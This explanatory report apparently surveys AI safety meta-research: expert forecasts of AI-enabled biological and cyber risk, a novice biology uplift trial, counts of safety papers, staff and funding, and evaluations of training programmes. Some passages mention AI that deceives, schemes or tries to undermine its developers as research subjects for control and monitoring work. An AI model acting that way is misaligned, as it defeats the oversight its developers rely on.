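Experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attacks, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the AI became more capable. Analysts can use these patterns to decide what to measure next. For example, better data on the number of attackers would probably narrow the range of the final risk estimate more than another study of a step whose probability every expert puts between 30% and 40%.

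In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available at the time already increased the modelled risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but published them so that critics could say which estimate they think is wrong and by how much, which is difficult with a statement such as "AI significantly increases the risk".

By the time of the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half of the tasks on Cybench. Estimates for AI that solves the whole benchmark are therefore getting closer to describing current AI, and outsiders may soon be able to check some of them. One of SaferAI's models predicts that, once AI can solve all the tasks on another benchmark, ransomware groups will attack so much more often that security firms should notice. But defences and criminal habits change at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any increase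 comes from AI. SaferAI thinks predicting the results of uplift trials before they come out would be a cleaner test.

### Asking biologists about epidemics

Research on biological risk provides some early evidence of how reliable expert estimates are. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic in 2028.

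The researchers then asked how the risk would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing problems with laboratory experiments. For this scenario, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline, and the generalists gave similar answers.

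The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants didn't expect AI to match teams of virologists on a test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found this by giving teams of virologists the same test and comparing the scores. Even people who worked in biosecurity had misjudged how close AI was to a level they considered dangerous.

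A second survey suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5%. Later in 2025, after o3 had reached that level on the test, the institute asked another group of forecasters and experts about a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion without killing 100,000 people. The two groups contained different people, and some in the second may not have known about o3's result. Still, people seem to react less to an actual test score than others had predicted when the score was hypothetical.

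One reason may be that forecasters imagine more than the stated condition. Someone who expects AI to reach a given level after 2030, but has to imagine it happening by early 2026, will probably also imagine faster progress in everything else. The 1.5% would then include the risk from that faster progress as well as the risk from an AI that can answer questions about virology.

Another pair of answers is hard to reconcile. When experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25%, slightly less than the 1.5% they gave when they assumed a high test score. An ability that millions of people have should be far more dangerous than a good result on a test. Perhaps the experts took the score as a sign of many other abilities. They may also have had only a rough sense that the risk would be "a few times higher" and given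 a similar number each time.

The experts were optimistic about safeguards. In the influenza scenario, their median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That drop is about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The estimate is useful for comparing policies because the same people judged the risk with and without the measures. But it assumes the measures work as intended, and nobody has tested it against an outcome.

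### Predicting a laboratory trial

A randomised trial let researchers compare experts' beliefs about uplift with a measured result, which is rarely possible. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that model how to build a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

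Before the trial's results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates that the trial's researchers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

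| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, but the median respondent had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists, so every group overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would increase that number.

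The trial is better evidence about the success rates than about the effect of AI. If AI had given novices a 16% chance of success, as the superforecasters predicted, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4%. But with nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

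Other measurements from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' median forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3, and the superforecasters' imply a ratio of 2. Although the virologists were furthest off about how many novices would succeed, they may have been closest about AI's relative benefit.

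The superforecasters predicted the success rates better, but this is also weaker evidence of skill than it appears. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The superforecasters also tended to expect less dramatic outcomes than specialists did. This helped them here because the true rates were low, but it had hurt their forecasts of AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

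The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. But the trial's researchers underestimated novices at one task, growing human cells. They expected it to be difficult because biologists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the people without AI managed it. The researchers were too optimistic about the other two core tasks. Experts who know a process well can still misjudge which part will stop a beginner.

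Together, the epidemic survey and the laboratory trial suggest that experts underestimate how soon AI will do well on tests and overestimate how much this will help people in practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit for work done on a computer. Novices using models from about the same period as the laboratory trial were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI. AI alone often did even better, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of it. Participants in the laboratory trial also had to handle cells and equipment, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

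In a risk model, these two errors would partly cancel. Believing that dangerous capabilities are five years away makes the risk estimate too low, while believing that they will turn novices into competent biologists makes it too high. But the errors may differ in size, and the second may shrink as people get better at using AI. Asking experts about test scores and practical success separately is therefore safer, because it keeps new evidence on one from getting mixed up with beliefs about the other.

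### How the result changed people's minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A small change is reasonable, because the trial covered one part of one route to an outbreak and the question also included accidental leaks from laboratories.

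Respondents had disagreed with one another by far more than this change. In the first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, after respondents had seen the result and one another's forecasts. Some had probably learned something, but as in any Delphi study, some may just have moved towards the group.

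The institute also tried something close to Cooke's idea. It scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the most accurate fifth, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% in the first survey and 0.10% in the second, somewhat lower than the whole group's. But the ranking is a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates, because all 12 questions concerned the same trial, and anyone who had guessed that novices would struggle would have done well on most of them.

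The respondents also said how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Having these answers in advance will make it harder to explain away a surprising result, but the respondents don't expect one soon. After seeing the first result, the median respondent predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of the predictions for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, which is a very narrow range given that four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%.

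## Counting the AI safety field: people, papers, agendas and money

Field meta-researchers study the AI safety field itself, rather than AI and its dangers as forecasters and elicitation researchers do. Donors want to know which problems have plenty of researchers and which have almost none, and newcomers want to know who works on what. AI safety has no professional register and no journal in which everyone publishes, so a few researchers make their own maps and counts.

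### Making a map

Gavin Leech and colleagues at Arb Research, a small consultancy, publish a yearly overview of technical work on AI safety. The third edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), covers the year to the end of November 2025.

Arb Research's map of AI safety covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It leaves out misuse, security, policy and strategy, so it excludes most forecasting and expert elicitation.

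The next step is to gather sources. Arb went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment researchers) and a year of Twitter posts. It found more than 2,000 links and kept about 700.

Arb then sorted the work into research agendas, which are groups of papers with similar methods or aims, or the same circle of collaborators. For example, the entry on using weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones describes the idea, names some of the researchers, lists their papers and gives an estimate of the agenda's size, equivalent to 2 to 20 people working full time. That range is wide, but it still shows that the agenda is small.

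Software can also sort papers by grouping those that use similar words. One team did this with 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety to find problems that both fields study. The method can reveal groups nobody thought to look for, but a person still has to decide what each group is about.

Anyone mapping the field also has to remove duplicates and ask the people described to check the result. A paper can appear under several of Arb's agendas, so adding up the papers under each agenda would count some more than once. More than 30 people gave Arb feedback, sources or advice, but some mistakes remained. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, a company on the map, pointed out that three of its papers had working links but wrong titles, and suspected that a language model had invented the titles. Arb had warned readers that it spent only about two hours on each entry and was not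 expert in most of the subjects.

The last step is to publish the data. Arb released a spreadsheet and its code, which lets readers correct an entry or apply a different rule without starting again.

### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts academic articles on AI safety, which it defines as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in the real world with minimal adverse side effects. This includes work on bias, explaining AI decisions, resisting malicious inputs and aligning AI with human values. ETO normally excludes studies of AI safety research, such as its own count.

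ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then looked for simple rules, many based on keywords, that could predict those labels, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database.

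ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports roughly 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or around 2% of all AI research. The number published each year about quadrupled over that period.

When a category is this rare, small classification errors can distort the total. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 articles are about safety, and a classifier finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,600 articles correctly and 980 incorrectly, which gives a share of 2.6% instead of 2%. Researchers can correct for this if they check a random sample by hand to estimate both error rates:

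true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

where s is the proportion of safety articles that the classifier finds and f is the proportion of other articles that it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.0258 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01) gives back 2%.

A 2026 project used a narrower definition and covered only the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 from their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. Papers on fairness, truthfulness and explaining AI decisions went into other categories. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

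Both counts show the field growing. ETO's figures imply growth of about 33% a year, while the number of safety papers at the conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, or about 83% a year. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions, because ETO's category includes subjects that were already large in 2018, while the narrower conference category started from almost nothing.

Counting by organisation instead of by topic would miss most of the safety papers in the conference data. The project searched these papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a connection in about 600, roughly a quarter. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so counting only papers with a confirmed connection would have missed 84% of the 2026 papers and shown 30-fold growth instead of more than 100-fold.

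Conference counts can also miss much of the work on a topic. The three conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control, which means getting useful work from an AI that may be trying to undermine its developers. Arb lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year. Researchers mostly publish this work outside the conferences, so a funder who looked only there might conclude that hardly anyone does it.

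Even two editions of the same count may not be comparable. ETO reported that 30% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had an American author, but that only 21% of those from 2019 to 2024 did. The two periods share five of their six years, so a change in who does the research can hardly explain such a large drop. ETO probably changed its database, or how it treats articles that don't list a country. Comparing years within one edition is a better way to tell whether America's share is falling.

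### Counting people

A much-quoted estimate from September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The researcher searched for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. He found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

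He published the full list, and readers soon found problems. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research is on the list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Some errors raise the total and others lower it, but the Berkeley reader expected undercounting to outweigh overcounting, because many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

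Apparent growth can also come from organisations that earlier counts missed. The same researcher estimated 100 non-technical staff in 2022 and listed 489 three years later, but 294 of the 489 work at organisations founded in 2022 or earlier. Either those organisations roughly tripled in size or, more likely, the first count missed many of their staff.

Estimates differ most on the number of safety staff inside AI companies, which rarely publish these figures. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, used figures from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The table compares the column's figure with two others.

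| Source | Who is counted | People |
|---|---|---|
| List of organisations | Technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 85 |
| Glass.ai | Staff doing safety-related work at those three companies and xAI | 373 |
| Arb Research | People across the industry who train models to behave as intended | Over 500 |

Glass.ai looked for anyone who might work on safety, including people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward. It found 119 people at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the list of organisations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's figures were too low, but would not give their own. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, which would make any count depend on how much of each person's job is about safety.

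Arb's figure is harder to interpret because it depends on what counts as safety work. Companies train their models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which also makes the models better products. Anyone who counts all of that work as safety will get a much larger field than someone who counts only work on preventing catastrophes. Replacing the company staff in the estimate of 1,100 with Glass.ai's 373 raises the total to about 1,400, and using Arb's broader group would raise it further.

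A researcher with two separate lists of people in the field can estimate how many people both lists missed. Suppose a search of staff pages finds 600 people, a search of publications finds 400, and 300 people are on both lists. The publication search found half of the people on the staff pages, so it seems to find about half of the field. That puts the whole field at about 800 people. The two lists together name 700, so about 100 are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. In AI safety it probably does, because well-known people are easier to find by either search, so the true number would be higher than 800.

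### Counting money

Estimates of funding are weaker than the counts of people and papers. *Field Building Analysis*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024, a figure it takes from someone else's overview. Dividing the midpoint of that range by 1,100 people gives about $109,000 each, which is plausible, but philanthropists don't pay for everyone in the headcount.

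Judging by the conference papers, such a total leaves out a lot. Of the safety papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next largest philanthropic funder. Philanthropic money for AI safety therefore seems to come largely from one source, but about 95% of the papers don't mention it. Universities, governments and companies must pay for much of the rest.

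Company spending could exceed the philanthropic total. If each of the 373 people Glass.ai counted costs $400,000 a year in salary and computing, which is only a guess, the four companies spend about $150 million a year on them.

Analysts also have to avoid counting the same dollar twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes $8 million on to researchers, adding up the announced grants gives $18 million. Similarly, counting the whole of a multi-year grant in the year it was announced overstates that year's spending.

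### Asking researchers what the field should work on

A map of the field can show that few people work on a problem, but not whether the problem is important or solvable, so some researchers have asked experts to rank priorities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked experts to rate 105 areas of technical research. The researchers invited 515 people, mainly those who had written important papers in those areas, and 53 rated at least one area.

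Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25. The number of people who rated each area is in brackets.

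| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
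| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means little with so few ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area's promise score would have been 19.8, putting it third. If that person had answered 3, it would have dropped out of the top five. The score for overseeing AI agents is better supported because nine people rated that area. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional.

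Respondents also rated only the areas they knew, and many knew an area because they had chosen to work on it. It is therefore unsurprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. Different people rated different areas, so a low-ranked area may just have had stricter raters. A future survey could give everyone the same ten areas to rate, or ask each person to divide an imaginary $100 million among areas outside their own speciality.

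The survey is more convincing where other work agrees with it. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. Several involved security, such as confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, also concludes that the most important security priorities tend to need large institutions or deep technical research, and mentions confidential computing. Donors with small budgets therefore have some reason to fund other work, though governments might start with these security areas.

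Combining a survey of research priorities with a map of existing research is more useful than either alone. An earlier map of AI companies' safety research found few or no papers on three subjects that the companies also had little incentive to study. One was the safety of many AI systems interacting, and respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey consistently rated work on it highly. That makes it a better candidate for outside funding than a subject that is only neglected or only important.

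*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, used the Delphi method to set priorities for AI forecasting. The experts surveyed gave high priority to checking partly resolved forecasts, making forecasts useful for decisions and finding out which measures of AI performance were good. They considered statistical methods more promising than expert judgement but thought judgement was a valuable addition. Their priorities have held up well, since forecasters in 2026 were still arguing about what time horizons measure and had only 38 resolved questions from the largest tournament on existential risk.

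### Who pays for the maps and who uses them

Most of these projects are small. The conference count had a small grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. ETO has a university centre's support, which helps explain why it can maintain a database of hundreds of millions of articles. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb's review and also funds many of the people on Arb's map, so an unflattering map could annoy both Arb's funder and its sources. Publishing the data and the inclusion rule lets outsiders check for favouritism.

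Some evidence suggests that people use the results. Semafor ran ETO's 2% figure as an exclusive in 2024, under a headline about how little safety research there was. *Field Building Analysis* repeats the headcount of 1,100. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists five earlier classifications of AI research, notes that the most recent covers only technical safety work done before a model's release, and focuses on the period after release. One reader of Arb's latest review wrote that it helps them understand the field every year. These examples show that people read this work, but they are weak evidence that anyone chose a different job or made a different grant because of it.

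The figures also lose their context as people repeat them. ETO calls its numbers estimates and says its definition is deliberately broad, but someone who hears that "2% of AI research is about safety" may think all of it concerns catastrophes, when much of it is about bias or explaining decisions. ETO acknowledges in its *Documentation* that there is no objectively correct way to decide whether a given article is AI safety research. It has also released its classifications for use with OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. This is the best reply to the charge that the boundaries are arbitrary, because a reader who disagrees with them can start from the labelled articles and remove those on bias.

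A more serious complaint is that counting papers doesn't measure progress. One good result may matter more than a hundred minor papers, and a company can publish a lot about safety while making little difference to its products. Even comparing companies by output is difficult. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of AI companies' publications, with the caveat that Google DeepMind's list was an index of papers, while the others' consisted of posts on their websites. ETO also reports citations, which measure attention from other researchers rather than whether the work makes AI safer. The average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

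Maps also go out of date quickly. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, 999 appeared in 2026, before one of that year's three conferences had taken place. A map finished at the end of 2025 would have missed 43% of the total. Automatic classification makes updates much easier, and Arb has considered replacing its yearly review with one that updates continuously. The priority survey will be harder to keep current, because O'Brien and colleagues needed about ten weeks and several rounds of reminders to get their 53 responses.

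## Evaluating training programmes and talent needs

Many newcomers to AI safety have taken a course or fellowship. The donors who fund these programmes want to know how many participants would have joined the field anyway, which a count of the field doesn't show. To decide which training to fund, they also want to know which skills employers can't find.

### From placements to counterfactual impact

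An evaluator starts by writing down what the programme should achieve, specifically enough to check. "Working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision" is a much better goal than "Helping talented people contribute to AI safety", which, like a vague forecasting question, is too unclear to check. The evaluator can often check the first goal on LinkedIn without a survey. The evaluator then follows everyone who took part, including those who dropped out, and finds similar people who didn't take part. The difference between the two groups' results is an estimate of the programme's counterfactual impact, and dividing the programme's cost by that impact gives the cost of each additional success.

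A hypothetical programme costs $2 million, and 30 of its 100 participants find jobs in AI safety. Of 100 similar applicants whom the programme rejected, 20 also find such jobs. The programme therefore seems to have added ten people at $200,000 each, rather than 30 at about $67,000 each.

Even with 100 people in each group, this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the true cost could be as low as $91,000 per additional placement, or the programme could have produced no additional placements. An evaluator would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 20%.

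An additional placement also adds nothing to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If that is true of half the ten jobs, the programme added five people at $400,000 each. But counting jobs leaves out the value of people starting sooner. Suppose the programme helped the other 20 people start work six months earlier, which adds ten years of work. If the ten additional people each stay for three years and displace nobody, the programme adds 40 years of work instead of 30, and the cost per year of work falls from $67,000 to $50,000.

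### What the programmes have published

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, checked what 17 of them had published about their results. She estimates that such programmes have received at least $70 million.

| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Results for a comparison group | 0 |
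| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the main figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define these roles or say how many graduates it followed. Other programmes report satisfaction or output rather than job outcomes. The 27 participants in ARENA's five-week course in autumn 2025 rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10. Anthropic says over 65% of the more than 200 people in its fellowship have published work from it, but people who win places on competitive programmes might well have published elsewhere.

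MATS, which pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks, has published more about its results than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) answered. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't answer were in the field, and 90% if all of them were. More recently, MATS has advertised that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. That is plausible, but as with the 30 placements in the example, there is no figure to compare it with.

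In the MATS alumni survey, 78% also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines two answers, and "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably". Alumni also had to guess what they would have done instead. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and she thinks people this motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into the field. But some of them may have been willing to work unpaid because they saw no other way in.

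A later MATS survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents. According to one analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results should be treated as an upper bound. The analysis is also inconsistent. Its table puts the share of respondents at AI safety organisations at 83% or more in every cohort, but its text gives 50–80% or more. In one recent cohort, 94% supposedly worked at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company.

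The reasons alumni gave for MATS's effect on their careers are more informative. Thirty-two people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make someone more useful to any employer, but a stronger CV may only help them beat another applicant to the same job. It can still save employers time choosing whom to interview.

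Outsiders have evaluated few of these programmes. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 that has commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. Arb Research carried out the assessment with a main evaluator who had no connection to the camp, though another member of Arb had taken part in early editions. The camp's organisers reported a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. According to the assessment, the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it to enter the field. The figure may therefore be closer to the $67,000 in the example than to the $200,000.

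Ranking programmes by such figures would be unwise. MATS's stipend and computing budget for summer 2026 is $27,000 per fellow. If 80% of fellows stay in the field, that is about $34,000 per remaining fellow, before housing, offices and staff. The camp looks cheaper, but the order could reverse if more of MATS's fellows needed the programme or did better research afterwards. Programmes can also count the same success more than once. If one person takes an introductory course, a technical bootcamp and a fellowship, all three can claim the job that follows.

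Comparison groups are more common in neighbouring fields. Future Academy, a careers programme in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, used a control group to evaluate itself. The programme cost $229,726, or about $11,000 per participant, and its staff estimated that each "counterfactual expected career contribution" cost about $10,000. To calculate this kind of score, an evaluator might, for example, raise their estimate of someone's expected contribution from 2 to 10 and credit the programme with a tenth of the increase, or 0.8. Crediting it with a fifth instead would halve the cost per unit. The staff had substantial doubts about all their results and worried that the conclusions could change within six months.

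### Using rejected applicants for comparison

Thomas-Walters recommends comparing applicants who narrowly won a place on a programme with those who narrowly missed one. If admission scores roughly reflect ability, the two groups should be nearly the same apart from the programme. Where there is a strict cut-off score, researchers can use regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in later success at the cut-off. Programmes already have applicants' scores, so they could do this with past cohorts if they had the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data.

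There is good evidence that small differences in these scores mean little. In a May 2026 analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three cohorts. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so applications may still be useful for excluding weak candidates. But the analysis suggests that the last person admitted and the first person rejected are hard to tell apart.

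MATS selects applicants in stages, so it has no single cut-off. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and the 600 or so with the best scores reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them. The programme made about 120 offers. Comparing applicants just above and below 600th place would reveal almost nothing about the programme's effect, because those near the bottom of the final stage hardly ever got an offer. The roughly 63 people on the waiting list would be a better comparison group, provided the evaluator removed anyone who later got a place. With groups of 120 and 63, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Most programmes are smaller than MATS, so they would have to pool their data.

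Rejected applicants are an imperfect comparison group even when they are as able as the accepted ones. Yale EA, a student group that tried to find out whether its application scores predicted anything, suspected that rejection discouraged people, which would make a programme look more effective than it is. Other rejected applicants join a similar programme or are accepted the next year, which makes the first programme look less effective than it is.

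The method also measures the effect on people who barely got in, who may not be the participants a programme's staff care about most. A staff member at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, replied to Thomas-Walters that the best three participants out of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says it would not exist without MATS. One such organisation could matter more than dozens of placements, and a comparison of near misses would probably not detect it. Thomas-Walters answers that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Her argument is stronger for jobs than for new organisations, since a founder may depend on meeting the right person at the right time.

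A lottery among good applicants would give clearer evidence. Ryan Kidd of MATS objects that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and won't accept random ones, that a slightly worse cohort would be a significant loss if advanced AI is only a few years away, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS rejected two years ago. If a programme does this itself, it should first publish its outcome measures and planned analysis, and have someone classify the careers without knowing who took part. Otherwise it could run the analysis privately and publish only a flattering result.

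*The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggests comparing the long-term results of several programmes. This would be useful to applicants, but the programmes differ in whom they admit as well as in what they teach. SPAR, a remote programme, recently accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS, so a gap between their alumni's results could come entirely from selection.

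### What employers say they lack

The value of a placement depends on how easily the employer could have found someone else. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The interviewees reported a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Organisations therefore hire very few juniors, even when they have money and promising applicants.

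If a lack of supervisors is what limits hiring, the case for training more junior researchers is weaker than the word "shortage" suggests. Another junior applicant mostly adds to the competition for jobs, whereas a new supervisor who can oversee four people makes room for four junior researchers. MATS trains junior researchers and depends on donors who want more of them, so it had little reason to exaggerate the need for senior staff. But 23 interviews can't show how large the shortage is, and managers may ask for senior staff simply because everyone would like experienced colleagues.

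Almost nobody has asked employers whom they would have hired instead. 80,000 Hours comes closest, describing 15 hires of people it had suggested to employers who "weren't otherwise exploring" them. This shows that the employers would have missed these particular people, though they might have found others who were just as good. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied.

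### The dispute over pipelines that favour researchers

Critics argue that training programmes mainly prepare people for research, although leaders report shortages in management, policy, communications and operations. A graduate of a selective fellowship for school students made this case in 2025 after failing to get into several other programmes. He counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, of which three were for non-researchers, and each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. He thought this imbalance also affects who gets other jobs, because a former research fellow can show commitment to the field more easily than an experienced manager from outside it.

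Later estimates support the claim about training. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the evidence on talent shortages, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research programmes in 2026. By another count, about seven fellowships train people for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows. These figures suggest that only one fellow in eight or nine is preparing for something other than research, while nearly half of the people in the best-known headcount of the field do non-technical work. The categories don't match exactly, because some non-technical work is policy research, which some research fellowships cover.

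The evidence of a shortage is weaker. The 2025 argument relied on a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable to recruit for. They were not a sample of AI safety employers, and a skill can be valuable without employers struggling to hire for it. The critic also described the top seven skills as management or communications. An experienced hiring manager replied that leadership and policy expertise are neither, and that policy already has a substantial training route. The critic said the reply had changed his mind.

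The hiring manager also preferred to train researchers as managers. He argued that they can learn to manage people on the job, while someone with a business degree can't quickly learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed from experience. But interviewees in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, which covers eight organisations, thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. Both views can be right about different jobs, since the head of a research team has to know which experiments are worth doing and a finance director doesn't.

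Not all eight organisations reported a shortage of such generalists. A reader who runs a careers bootcamp was surprised to hear that experienced people were scarce, because many of its participants were accomplished professionals who wanted to move into fields such as AI safety. In a follow-up study with 25 more interviews, one organisation reported 670 applications for one special projects job, and one manager regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage. Some jobs still stayed open for months.

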